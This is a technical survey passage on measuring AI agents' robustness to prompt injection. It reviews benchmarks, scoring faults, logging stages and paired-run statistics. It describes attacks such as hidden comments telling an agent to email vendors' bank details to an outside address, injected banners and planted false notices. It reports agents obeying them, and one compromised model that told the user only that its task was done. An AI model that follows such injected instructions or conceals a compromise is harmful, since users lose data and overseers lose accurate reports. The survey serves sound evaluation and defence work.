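Agents under attack often pursued both the user's goal and the attacker's, as they did with TAB's distractors. Sehwag and colleagues base this on a model's judgments of the transcripts, but their program-checked scores lead to the same conclusion for at least one model. With the attack in the reply, Kimi K2.5 completed 51% of the users' tasks and achieved 63% of the attackers' goals, so it must have done both in at least 14% of runs. The attacks still lowered Kimi's task completion, which was 79% when the reply was clean.

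Defences again reduced task completion, but limiting the agent's tools reduced it less than filtering its text. With Gemini 3 Flash, a filter that deletes suspicious passages lowered attack success from 36% to 27% and completion of tasks with clean replies from 55% to 25%. Removing tools that the task did not seem to need lowered attack success to 24% and completion to 49%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the text filter stopped more attacks than the tool restriction did, but it also reduced task completion much more.

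Restricting tools worked far worse for Li and colleagues, cutting GPT-4o's completion of clean tasks from 53% to 8%. Their method selected the tools at the start, before the agent had met the instructions that called for others, whereas Sehwag and colleagues' method selected them after the reply had arrived. The models and tasks also differ, but the timing probably explains much of the gap.

### Is it wrong to follow a harmless note?

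One could object that TAB penalises good behaviour. A new employee who found a note asking everyone to record their package versions would probably do it, and few managers would complain. Coding agents are also designed to load files of standing instructions. Many of TAB's distractors sound like project policy, and those that fit the task most closely include a reason connected to it. The user never told the agent to ignore such notes.

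The objection has some force, particularly against reading a low R as a security failure, because an agent that readily does harmless chores may still refuse to obey an attacker. GPT-5.5 carried out 73% of the distractors it saw in TAB, but in Sehwag and colleagues' tests it obeyed none of the 728 injections in ordinary tool output. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 88% and about 1%.

These models may be able to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, or they may just recognise familiar attacks. Li and colleagues think many newer models have trained on widely used attack templates. Putting both kinds of instruction in the same tasks, as in the four-version design, would help show which explanation is right.

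But some of the notes are riskier to follow than a list of packages. They include instructions to register an SSH key (a login credential), schedule a recurring job or install a script that Git will run automatically. A careful employee would check before doing any of these. Some notes also appear in unlikely places, such as a file of DNA sequences or the output of a command that lists files. TAB's agents often had little evidence that anyone with authority over the project had written the note.

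An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by stating the rule in the user's request. If the user says to do only what the request asks, carrying out the note is an error. Ignoring a genuine project convention is an error if the user says to follow the project's conventions. It would also help to record whether the agent told the user about the extra action or asked first, because a check for leftover files can't distinguish an agent that did either from one that acted silently. Without a stated rule, R measures how strictly an agent keeps to the request, and users will differ on how strict they want it to be.

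### False claims

An agent could do well on TAB by using facts and refusing requests that did not come from the user. Much of the information the cues restore is factual, such as file names, port numbers and version numbers, while every distractor is a request for an action. This strategy fails when the facts are wrong.

*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, a benchmark that tests this. In one scenario, the agent has to choose the address for exporting a report. The current request and the official registry give one address, but an old note contains a false claim that this address failed its checks and that another has worked repeatedly. The agent fails if it records the address from the note. In every case, the agent can check the claim. Some of the other false claims also recommend an action, so claims and instructions are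 not always clearly distinct.

Sheng and colleagues ran 55 such cases five times on each of 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Agents took the false path in 3,206 of the 3,850 runs, or 83%. The rate ranged from 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw.

The way they produced the cases limits what the 83% can mean. In each of five rounds, a program wrote one case for each of 11 scenarios, ran it on every combination, and used a summary of the results to guide the next case. After the first round, it was therefore using these same agents' earlier behaviour to write cases, and a different number of rounds might have given a different rate. Results for each round would show how much the feedback affected the rate. Sheng and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and say that its rates do not estimate how often deployed agents fail.

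The variation between scenarios is more informative than the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never took the false path when deciding whether to apply a database migration, and took it in 4% of runs when deciding whether to replace a credential. But it took the false path every time when choosing a login library or a source of billing records. The model may check more carefully before actions that look risky. In one migration case, it read a downloaded script, saw that running it would overwrite its decision, and consulted the project's records instead.

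The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In the login-library scenario, Qwen3.6-Plus took the false path in 2 of 25 runs in Codex and all 25 in OpenClaw, but the scaffolds' overall averages are much closer.

EnvTrustBench has a similar problem to pure attack tests. In all 11 scenarios the notice is false and the established record is right, so an agent that never believed a notice would score perfectly. In practice, services do change their addresses and credentials do expire. Adding cases where the notice is true and the older record is out of date would show whether an agent checks claims or just distrusts them.

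*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did include true claims. Agents had to judge whether statements were true from ten search results, some of which the researchers had replaced with false passages. The agents had no other source, so the best response to conflicting passages was often to give no verdict. The researchers excluded cases where agents gave no verdict and measured the share of verdicts that were wrong. For five older models, this share was 8% with clean results and 58% with half the passages replaced. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 43% with half replaced.

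A separate test changed only how confident the wording was. The older models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording and 6.8% of those with confident wording. Cautious wording may lead agents to dismiss good evidence. However, the percentages for each model imply only about ten errors with cautious wording and five with confident wording, so the finding needs a larger test.

Zhan and colleagues also planted fake papers in a network of academic citations, where following references led the agent in circles. The newer models entered these traps in 73% of runs. The task requires following references, and an agent may have to open a fake paper to find out that it is fake, so the time it then wastes is a better measure of its judgement than whether it entered the trap. Fakes made up 19% of the papers Claude Sonnet 4.6 visited and 57% of those Qwen3.5 visited.

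One of the older models, Llama-3-70B, both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered a trap in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues sensibly treat such an agent as untested, even though its trap rate across all runs, 5.6%, makes it seem the most robust. Their remedy is to report the trap rate among only the runs in which the agent did both. This leaves out most of Llama-3-70B's trapped runs, since 5.6% of 450 is about 25. A better denominator would be the runs in which the agent received a reference to a fake paper, whether or not it followed the reference.

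## Checking delivery and scoring what the agent did

To choose the right denominator, an evaluator has to know whether the added content reached each agent and what the agent did next. The final score doesn't show this, so every run needs a log of both.

### Six stages to log

| Stage | What to record | Likely cause if this is the first stage missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content placed | The text or element is at its intended address when the run starts | The test program failed to insert it |
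| Content shown | It appears in an observation sent to the model | The agent got lost or took another route, the run ended early, or the scaffold cut the content out |
| Agent engaged | The agent clicks the added element or says it will follow the instruction | The agent overlooked, ignored or rejected the content |
| Forbidden action attempted | The agent issues a call or click that serves the attacker and that the user did not authorise | The agent changed its mind or ran out of steps |
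| Goal achieved | The attacker's condition comes true | The agent lacked the skill or the steps to finish, or a defence blocked it |
| Effect still present | The condition still holds when the run ends | The agent or a later event undid the change |

Evaluators still need to check separately whether the agent completed the user's task. For harmless stray instructions, they can use the same log and look for the unrequested action instead of the forbidden one. They also need to check the logs of clean runs to measure the background rate, which is how often the agent takes that action when the instruction is absent.

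Recording exposure while the agent runs, as Mavali and colleagues do with their markers, is more reliable than working it out afterwards. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp searched ActBench's finished logs, they could locate the agent's first contact with the attack in 97% of runs where the attack came through an online service, but in only 69% of runs where it came through local files, memory or tool descriptions. An attack success rate among "exposed" runs would therefore depend partly on which runs had readable logs.

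Showing that the agent saw the attack doesn't prove that the attack was a serious test, either. *GRAD* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, makes this point after a direct attack succeeded in none of 68 runs. Such a result can mean that the agent is robust or that the attack is weak.

The middle stages are the hardest to score. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two scorers to the same 14,560 runs. Their rates for full success were close, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rate for partial compliance was 2.0% with one scorer and 7.3% with the other. Where possible, evaluators should define engagement and attempts by something observable, such as a click or a tool call.

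### An audit of attacks that never arrived

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited one injection-attack benchmark and found four faults that each produced believable but wrong numbers.

The worst problem was in delivery. The test program inserted a payload only if a free-text description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Most descriptions didn't match, so 39 of the 43 payloads (91%) never entered the environment. In those runs the agent saw only the default content that all the scenarios shared, but the program gave no warning and still counted them as attacks.

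Shaw's corrected version replaces the description with an address that a program can look up, such as a file path, an email's position in the mailbox or a column in a database table. If the address doesn't exist, the run stops.

This benchmark recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever the agent did with it. Undelivered attacks could therefore make the agent look vulnerable, when they would normally make it look safe.

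One of Shaw's scenarios shows how this goes wrong. The user asks the agent to open a checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor is in the database. A hidden comment in the checklist tells the agent to look up the vendors' bank accounts and email them to an outside address. The attacker therefore needs the database tool and the email tool. Suppose the agent ignores the comment and does the following:

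1. It reads the checklist.
2. It searches the database for each vendor's name.
3. It writes the results into the checklist.

The agent has done exactly what the user asked, but it used the database tool, which is on the attacker's list. A scorer that checks only tool names therefore records a compromise.

Putting conditions on a call's arguments (the details the agent passes to the tool) corrects this. In this scenario, the attack counts as successful only if the agent sends an email to an address at the attacker's domain. A single call must meet all the conditions, so that an innocent email and an innocent query are not together scored as a successful attack.

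Shaw applied both rules to the same 258 attack runs. Scoring by tool name gave an attack success rate of 21.7% (56 runs), and checking arguments gave 1.2% (3 runs), so 53 of the 56 apparent successes were false. The runs came from the corrected version of the benchmark, and some had defences switched on. The 21.7% is therefore the old rule's result on these runs, not a rate published for the original benchmark.

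### Blaming the defence for other failures

The third fault made defences appear to block more legitimate work than they did. All the scenarios shared a few emails, a few files and one database table, so agents often looked for files that did not exist. The benchmark counted the resulting failures as "false rejections", meaning legitimate work that the defence had blocked. It did the same when a model couldn't produce a valid tool call at all. The clearest sign of the problem was that agents with no defence also had a high false-rejection rate.

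Shaw gives each scenario its own mailbox, files and tables, so the user's task is possible and one run cannot alter the next. A separate test of ten trivial tasks checks whether a model can use tools at all. Gemma 4 12B, which an earlier report had described as unable to use tools, passed all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten. Its attack success rate would have been low, but Shaw calls its security unmeasurable.

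When Shaw removed failures due to missing resources or incapacity from a set of 282 harmless runs, the false-rejection rate fell from 10.3% to 6.7%. But the corrected measure, like the old one, still includes false rejections when there is no defence. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate is 7.7% without a defence, which must reflect ordinary failures or an overly strict check, and 11.5% when a second model reviews each call. The difference, about two tasks out of 52, is a better measure of that defence's effect on harmless tasks.

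Shaw also still scores the user's task by tool name, counting it as complete if the agent has called every required tool. An agent that queries the wrong vendor or writes nonsense into the checklist can therefore pass. The argument checks that corrected the attack scores would help here too.

The last fault was that the benchmark saved only overall percentages, with no record of individual calls, arguments or outputs, which made the other faults hard to find. The corrected version saves a trace of every run, including the environment, each call and its result, anything a defence blocked, and the agent's final answer. Anyone can use these traces to re-score the runs without paying for new ones, or to check whether a compromised agent told the user. In the one attack that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra without a defence, the model reported only that the user's task was done.

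### Checks before the first run

Shaw's program refuses to start if a scenario cannot measure what it is supposed to measure. Besides looking up the payload's address, it checks that:

- the user's task involves reading the place where the payload sits;
- the tools and database columns in the attacker's condition exist;
- the environment contains what the user's task requires.

The attacker's condition can also be wrong in ways these checks would miss. *GRAD* excluded one banking attack before its tests because the scorer required a recurring payment, which conflicted with the state of the payment it was checking. Running a scripted version of the attack without a model should expose such conflicts.

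Detecting an attack depends on checking the right arguments. In one example from *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the user wants to request $31 from a friend for dinner, and the attack changes the amount to $300. The tool and the recipient are correct, so only a check of the amount would reveal the attack. It also matters who caused the change, because a biller is allowed to set the amount on its own invoice but the sender of an unrelated email is not. Wang and colleagues prefer fixed rules for checking arguments, and use a model as judge when success depends on meaning, such as whether a freely worded email leaks a secret.

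### How much the corrections changed

The largest correction was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose attack success rate fell from 62.8% to zero. In the corrected test, the model read the injected content in 41 of 43 attacks and never carried out the instruction, so the zero rate was not a result of the model failing to reach the injected content.

Part of the fall may be real, however. Shaw says the old benchmark in effect repeated one crude payload in place of the missing ones, while the corrected version delivers subtler, multi-step attacks. Llama may have obeyed the crude payload in some of the old runs. Shaw therefore concludes only that the reported vulnerability did not survive a valid test, not that the model is safe. Delivering the crude payload in the new environments and scoring it by arguments would show how much of the 62.8% was false.

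The audit covers a single benchmark, so it shows how large these errors can get but not how common they are in other benchmarks. Shaw's own tests use five tools, and the attacks in them do not adapt to the defence.

### Checking the user's goal, the attacker's goal and recovery

Shaw's attack conditions look at the agent's calls. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, look at what changed on the website. Their benchmark, REEF, has nine simulated sites that return to the same state before every run. ANGLER is the program that attacks agents on these sites and adapts its attacks to the results of earlier runs. Each run has three checks:

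- the user check tests whether the agent achieved the user's goal;
- the attacker check tests whether the attacker's goal came true and still holds at the end;
- the recovery check tests whether an earlier malicious change has disappeared by the end.

The attacker check must be false before the agent starts. Otherwise, for example, an attack that aims to switch off a setting that is already off would count as a success in every run.

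The recovery check distinguishes an agent that never made the malicious change from one that made it but whose change was no longer present at the end. This distinction is useful for account settings and shopping carts. Recovery is less reassuring after a password leak, because the recipient can still use the password after the message is deleted. When harm can't be undone, evaluators should count the attack as successful once its goal has been achieved, even if no trace remains.

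Huang and colleagues also record engagement, which they define as activating the button or link in the injected content. That click can take the agent to a second page with more injected text meant to get it to complete the attack.

One of their attack types, "distraction injection", is a banner or notice beside the normal page, typically claiming that the page is out of date and needs extra action. It is an injection attack and not environmental noise because the banner carries a malicious goal. The word "distraction" describes how the attack looks. These are the results for five of the eight models and the overall rates.

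| Model | Engaged with the banner | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| All eight models | 47.0% | 17.8% |

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test hardly ever engaged, but GLM-5V-Turbo shows that this isn't true of every recent model. The 47% also doesn't estimate how often agents click harmless banners. Measuring that would require a matched banner whose button leads somewhere harmless.

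The gap between 47.0% and 17.8% shows that many agents clicked without completing the attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents may abandon the attack partway through. Alternatively, agents may have tried to finish it and failed, which a log of attempted actions would show.

An attack can succeed without the recorded click, so the 38% obtained by dividing the second rate by the first is not necessarily the share of engaged agents that went on to achieve the goal. With instructions placed in ordinary page text, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an attack success rate of 2.2% and an engagement rate of zero. It may have followed the text without using the button, or reached the attacker's goal for some other reason. Evaluators should therefore check each stage separately in every run rather than infer the earlier stages from a later one.

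Agents completed 61.9% of the user's tasks without attacks and 44.4% with ANGLER's attacks. All eight agents lost at least 12 percentage points, including the two that almost never engaged with injected page content. Some of the loss probably comes from another attack type, which adds text to the user's request and succeeded against those two agents in 33% and 40% of runs. But banners and pop-ups may also have disrupted agents that never clicked them, as blank pop-ups did in the 2024 tests by Zhang, Yu and Yang. The completion rates combine all the attack types, so the effect of each can't be separated.

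### Starting the agent at the injection

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) has 864 cases in which an agent looks up instructions on a forum, in a chat or on a shared drive, and then follows them on a desktop computer. In early tests, GPT-4o often got lost before it reached the page that contained the attack. In the benchmark's "decoupled" setting, a script carries out the first actions, so the agent starts on that page.

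This makes poor navigation much less likely to be mistaken for resistance. It also makes the later gaps easier to interpret. GPT-4o pursued the attacker's goal in 92% of cases and achieved it in 66%. In forum attacks that aimed to steal a file, it pursued the goal in 88% of cases and never achieved it. The pattern resembles WASP's "security by incompetence", though the ten-step limit may also have prevented some thefts. The judging model counted stated intentions as well as actions, so these attempt rates cover both the engagement and attempt stages of the log.

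Liao and colleagues then ran 50 tasks from the normal starting point, with up to 50 steps, and sorted the outcomes by hand. They tested Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, both with its safety and permission checks and with a simulated user who approves everything.

| | Operator | Operator, checks approved | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, decoupled | 46% | 94% | 100% |
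| Attack success, full task | 10% | 42% | 50% |
| Full tasks: never reached the injection | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Full tasks: ignored the injection | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Full tasks: tried to obey but failed | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Full tasks: stopped by a check | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Full tasks: attack succeeded | 5 | 21 | 25 |

Liao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings largely to limited ability, such as poor navigation. That explanation fits Claude, which got lost or failed to complete the attack in 22 of its 25 unsuccessful cases, but not Operator. With its checks on, Operator failed to reach the injection in only four cases, while the checks stopped 33. When the checks were approved, it ignored the injection more often than it got lost.

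The choice of tasks also exaggerates the difference. Liao and colleagues picked these 50 because attacks on them had succeeded most often in the decoupled setting, so some of those successes were probably due to chance. Their decoupled results also count an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs. For GPT-4o across all cases, requiring success in all three would lower the rate from 66% to 42%.

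Starting at the injection has other drawbacks. The agent has no record of navigating to the page, and some agents wasted steps by leaving it and then returning. Liao and colleagues adjusted the user's requests to prevent this, so the two settings differ in wording as well as starting point. The ten-step limit also left agents little time to return to the user's task after a diversion, which makes the decoupled setting a poor test of success under attack. Because the benchmark adds no clutter around the injection, it doesn't test whether a busy page would change the agent's response.

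The decoupled setting matters less for agents that navigate well. Claude Opus 4.6 never got lost in the 50 full tasks. It identified the injection as an attack in 25 of them, and the attack succeeded in the other 25. For weaker agents, evaluators should publish both the decoupled and full-task rates, since the decoupled rate measures how the agent responds to an attack it sees, while the full-task rate also depends on whether the agent reaches the attack.

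### Failures that belong to the test

Even with a complete log, readers will misjudge the agent if the task itself is broken. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from REEF, generated new tasks from existing benchmarks to study why agents fail. In an audit of 940 failures, 95.0% were substantive, 3.1% were artefacts of the harness (the scaffold) and 1.9% were artefacts of formatting. About one failure in 20 was therefore little evidence of the agent's ability to do the task.

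That share is low partly because the team had already discarded many bad tasks. Over 1,451 rounds of task building, 349 candidates failed an automatic test, which required a reference solution to pass and an agent that did nothing to fail. A reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault it found, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. In 255 rounds, the scoring program required something the instructions had not mentioned. A benchmark without this screening would probably have a larger share of false failures.

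Some faults remained after the screening. A manual check of 20 environments found a wrong expected answer in one, and either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format in six. This is compatible with the low share of formatting failures, because the sample is small and an ambiguous format won't make every agent fail. Neither figure applies directly to an injection benchmark, where the payload and the attacker's check can also have faults.

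Tasks that every agent fails deserve particular suspicion because they may be unsolvable. The ProbeAgent team reran the reference solution in nine such environments and it passed in all of them, so those tasks were at least solvable.

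## Comparing paired runs and allowing for chance

Even when a task is solvable and its log is complete, an agent can pass it on one run and fail it by chance on the next, with nothing changed. So if an agent passes a task without an attack and fails it with one, that doesn't prove the attack had any effect.

### Why identical runs differ

Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but even at zero, rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change the output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole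 directory and found the right place.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran six combinations of model and scaffold at two temperatures, ten times each, on 500 software tasks. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34% of the tasks in an average run, but over five attempts it would solve 53% at least once and 16% every time.

A steady average can hide this instability. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that five runs of one coding agent had overall scores with a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

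The computer running the test also affects an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. With the recommended limits strictly enforced, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, such as the system killing a program during a brief spike in memory use. With no limits, the infrastructure error rate was 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

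Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Tripling the limits cut errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits then raised success by almost 4 points, because agents could use methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, giving agents five times the baseline memory raised success by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups match.

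Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured the effect. Tool faults also add chance variation, as in the simulated environment where Pakhomov and Nijkamp made tools fail at random. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that a provider can change a hosted model's software or routing without users knowing.

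Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also show that comparing only a few runs can easily mislead. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

For an injection test, the clean and attacked runs should have the same machine limits, and the evaluator should alternate between them so that a slow hour affects both.

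### Four results for each pair

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent to resist injections and tested it on 150 form-filling tasks. One model simulated the web pages, another played the attacker, and a third judged whether the agent had completed the user's task. The attacker could request one injection per run. Each attacked run has a matching clean run with the same agent version, task and random seed, and 9,449 pairs have a verdict on both runs.

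| | Attacked run succeeds | Attacked run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 48.9% | 29.1% | 78.0% |
| Clean run fails | 5.5% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| Total | 54.4% | 45.7% | 100% |

In 48.9% of the pairs, the agent succeeded both with and without the attack. It succeeded only in the clean run in 29.1% and only under attack in 5.5%. Clean success is therefore 48.9 + 29.1 = 78.0%, and success under attack is 48.9 + 5.5 = 54.4%. The net loss is 23.6 points, the difference between the two kinds of flip (29.1 − 5.5). The totals are slightly off because of rounding.

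Some of the agents that succeeded in the clean run got lucky and would have failed a second clean run, so it would be wrong to say that attacks broke 29.1% of the runs.

Suppose an agent has probability p of completing a task without an attack and q with one, and that the two runs are independent. The expected shares of flips are:

- from success to failure: p(1 − q);
- from failure to success: (1 − p)q.

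Subtracting the rate of flips to success from the rate of flips to failure leaves the true loss, p − q, where p is the success rate without the attack and q is the rate with it. If the attack does nothing and p and q are both 80%, 16% of pairs will still flip to failure and 16% to success by chance. Counting only the flips to failure would give a false loss of 16 points.

Hashmi and colleagues treat the 5.5% of reverse flips as a measure of chance variation, but this measure is only rough. If an attack lowers q from 80% to 30%, reverse flips fall from 16% to 6%, because the agent under attack succeeds less often, including on tasks where the clean run failed. Reverse flips then understate how often clean runs disagree. They can also overstate it, since added content may occasionally help an agent by accident.

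Repeating the clean runs is better, and Hashmi and colleagues publish enough data to do the calculation. Before any training, the agent passed 95 of the 150 tasks in all three clean runs, 22 in none, and the other 33 in one or two. If we pick two of the three runs of one of these 33 tasks in random order, the chance that the first succeeded and the second failed is one in three. A success is therefore followed by a failure in 33/150 × 1/3 = 7.3% of clean pairs. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the fully trained agent.

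When the second run was under attack, the outcome flipped to failure in about 32% of pairs for the original agent and 29% for the trained agent. More than a fifth of these flips would be expected without any attack. Reverse flips made up about 5% of pairs for both agents, somewhat fewer than in the clean comparison, as the formula predicts. The paired clean runs used different seeds, but each attacked run shared a seed with its partner. If sharing a seed makes runs more alike, the estimates of chance flips to failure, 7.3% and 6.0%, are slightly too high. Repeating clean runs with the same seed would show by how much.

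The net loss of 23.6 points also measures the effect of having this attacker present, whether or not the agent read an injection. The three versions of the attacker requested an injection in only 67% to 81% of runs, and the exact text meant to mark the injection appeared on the page in fewer than 0.5%. The simulator may have reworded the injection, but there is no confirmation that the agent saw it.

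Hashmi and colleagues also calculate the trained agent's loss using only attacked runs with an injection request, which raises it from 23.9 to 31.9 points. But they subtract the success rate on those runs from the clean success rate on all tasks, including tasks where the attacker requested nothing. It would be fairer to compare each run that had a request with its paired clean run.

Some flips may be weak evidence about the agent. In 13.4% of the flips to failure, the agent took the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. For example, after the agent clicked the submit button, the simulated site might show a notice that it had blocked the submission, and the agent would report this to the user. Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether tasks were still possible after an injection.

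The simulator and judge were also lenient. They passed the original agent on 75% of clean tasks, but it passed only 26% in a real browser with a fixed check of the submitted form. Nobody has tested the attacks in the browser, so the size of the loss there is unknown.

### How much evidence the pairs contain

Hashmi and colleagues tested seven versions of the agent with three seeds and three versions of the attacker, so each of the 150 tasks appears in up to 63 pairs. Pairs from the same task tend to have similar results, since an easy task is usually easy with any seed. Treating all 9,449 pairs as independent would make the result look far too precise.

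For n independent pairs, of which a share F flips to failure and a share R flips to success, the standard error of the net loss is:

√((F + R − (F − R)²) / n)

With n = 9,449 pairs, the 95% interval is the net loss plus or minus 1.1 points. If all the pairs from a task always had the same result, there would be only 150 independent observations, and the interval would be plus or minus 8.6 points. The correct margin is probably between these two. Hashmi and colleagues do not report a confidence interval.

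A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the net loss is to resample whole tasks. A program draws 150 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs from each task together and recalculates the net loss. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In this benchmark, 50 tasks are close variants of eight parent tasks, so the program should also keep each family of related tasks together.

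Pakhomov and Nijkamp resampled tasks in this way for ActBench. They found that 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through online services, with an interval of 80.1% to 89.4%. Treating the 9,199 successful attacks as independent would have given an interval of roughly 84.2% to 85.6%, about one-sixth as wide.

The spread between seeds is no substitute for such an interval. Hashmi and colleagues report the trained agent's success under attack as 57.48 ± 0.56%, where 0.56 is the standard deviation of three averages over the same 150 tasks. It doesn't measure how much the result depends on which tasks they chose.

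Pairing reduces the uncertainty. With 150 independent pairs and the shares in the table, the interval is plus or minus 8.6 points, compared with 10.4 for two unrelated sets of 150 runs. Readers need all four shares to calculate the narrower interval, because the clean and attacked success rates alone don't show how many tasks flipped.

The number of repeats an evaluator needs depends on the size of the effect. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, on their 500 tasks, an evaluator would usually need 36 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, 9 runs for 2 points and 2 runs for 5 points. With 150 similar tasks, the variance of each run's average score would be more than three times as high, so detecting a 2-point difference would take about 30 runs. Detecting large attack effects takes far fewer. Repeats only reduce uncertainty about results on the chosen tasks,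 and finding out whether those results hold for other tasks requires testing more tasks.

One run in each condition can still be enough to estimate an average effect if there are many tasks, but it can't show whether an individual flip was due to chance. This limit applies to *INFUSE*, which pairs each attacked run with a clean one but runs each combination only once.

### A baseline from an unmodified shop

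*Who Pays the Price?* introduces StakeBench, which tests shopping agents with malicious instructions in product reviews. A judging model gives each run three separate yes-or-no labels:

- attack success: the agent carried out the action that the attacker wanted;
- task deviation: the agent failed the user's task or materially changed its outcome;
- behavioural irregularity: the agent behaved erratically, for example by going in loops or claiming that a product did not exist when it did.

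An attack can succeed without causing task deviation. In some tasks, the user allows the agent to buy a different product if the reviews recommend one, so an agent that buys the attacker's product because of a planted review has also completed the user's task.

For the baseline, the researchers ran each of 60 cases three times in a shop with no injections, giving 180 runs for each pairing of agent and model. The table shows how many percentage points higher the two failure rates were under attack.

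| Agent and model | Task deviation | Behavioural irregularity |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | +17.2 | +1.1 |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +16.1 | +5.0 |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | +20.6 | +2.2 |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +27.2 | +15.0 |

If the 180 runs were independent, the margin of error from chance would be at most about 10 points either way for each gap. The gaps in task deviation are larger than that. But the 60 cases come from only five attack templates, so it is less certain that other attacks would have similar effects.

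Only the 15-point gap in irregularity, or 27 runs out of 180, clearly stands out. Most of the other gaps are much weaker evidence. An increase of 1.1 points is two runs, and 2.2 points is four. The judge also disagreed with human reviewers on about 12% of the irregularity labels.

The 60 cases also seem to differ from the full benchmark. For BrowserUse with GPT-5, attacks through reviews caused task deviation in 19.2% of all runs, but in the 60 cases they raised the deviation rate by 20.6 points over the baseline. Attacks must therefore have disrupted these cases more than average, so subtracting their baseline from the main results would be misleading.

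Clean runs of this kind are cheap. The whole study cost about $850, including discarded runs and the judge, which averages under 25 cents for each of the 3,168 attacked runs and 720 baseline runs. Coding tasks can cost much more; Bjarnason and colleagues used an average of more than 400,000 tokens per run.

### Replaying a run up to the injection

Two complete runs can drift apart before the agent meets any added content. Replaying one run up to the injection removes this difference. Hashmi and colleagues use replay to train their attacker, though the 9,449 pairs come from complete runs. The procedure is as follows:

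1. The agent attempts each task several times without an attack, and the program saves the history of each run.
2. The attacker model proposes an injection and a step at which to insert it.
3. The program restores each saved run at that step, and the simulator produces the next page with the injection in it.
4. The agent continues from there, and the judge decides whether it completes the task.
5. The attacker earns credit for each run that succeeded without the injection and fails with it, provided that the injection appeared on the page.

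The attacker gets no credit for runs that had already failed, so tasks the agent couldn't do don't count in its favor, but chance failures still can. The continuation has the same history, next action and seed as the original run, but the model server's random state is different, so some continuations would fail even without an injection. Choosing only runs that succeeded makes such failures more likely, because some of those successes were lucky. To measure an attack's effect, an evaluator should also continue each saved run several times without the injection.

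*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) replayed the tool calls from clean runs of four models and added the injection. In 85% to 89% of cases, replay made no difference to the prompt, which matched the one from the separate attacked run token for token. The injection usually came early, before the two runs had diverged. Replay will matter more in tasks where the agent works for a long time before it encounters the injection.

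Like RedTeamCUA's decoupled setting, replay skips the steps on which an agent can get lost. In a StakeBench test with BrowserUse, attacks succeeded in 71% of runs when the agent did the whole task and in 97% when it began at the injected review. The researchers attribute the difference to agents failing before they reached the review. A result from replayed runs therefore applies only to agents that have reached the content being tested.

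### Explaining a single failure

Paired runs estimate how often an attack causes failure, but an evaluator may also want to know why a particular run failed. Usually, a person or a model reads the transcript and names the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a reader can see what happened before a failure but can't tell whether it caused the failure. They cite MAST, a classification of agent failures whose developers found that agents often failed to check results in successful runs too.

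Their alternative is to save the agent's situation partway through the run, change one thing in the history it sees, and let it continue. They describe four kinds of change:

- *Repaired history* corrects earlier mistakes in the record.
- *A change of source* keeps the text identical but attributes it to someone else, such as a tool instead of the user.
- *Placebo content* replaces part of the history with harmless text of the same length.
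- *A planted error* adds a mistake or an outdated fact that was not there before.

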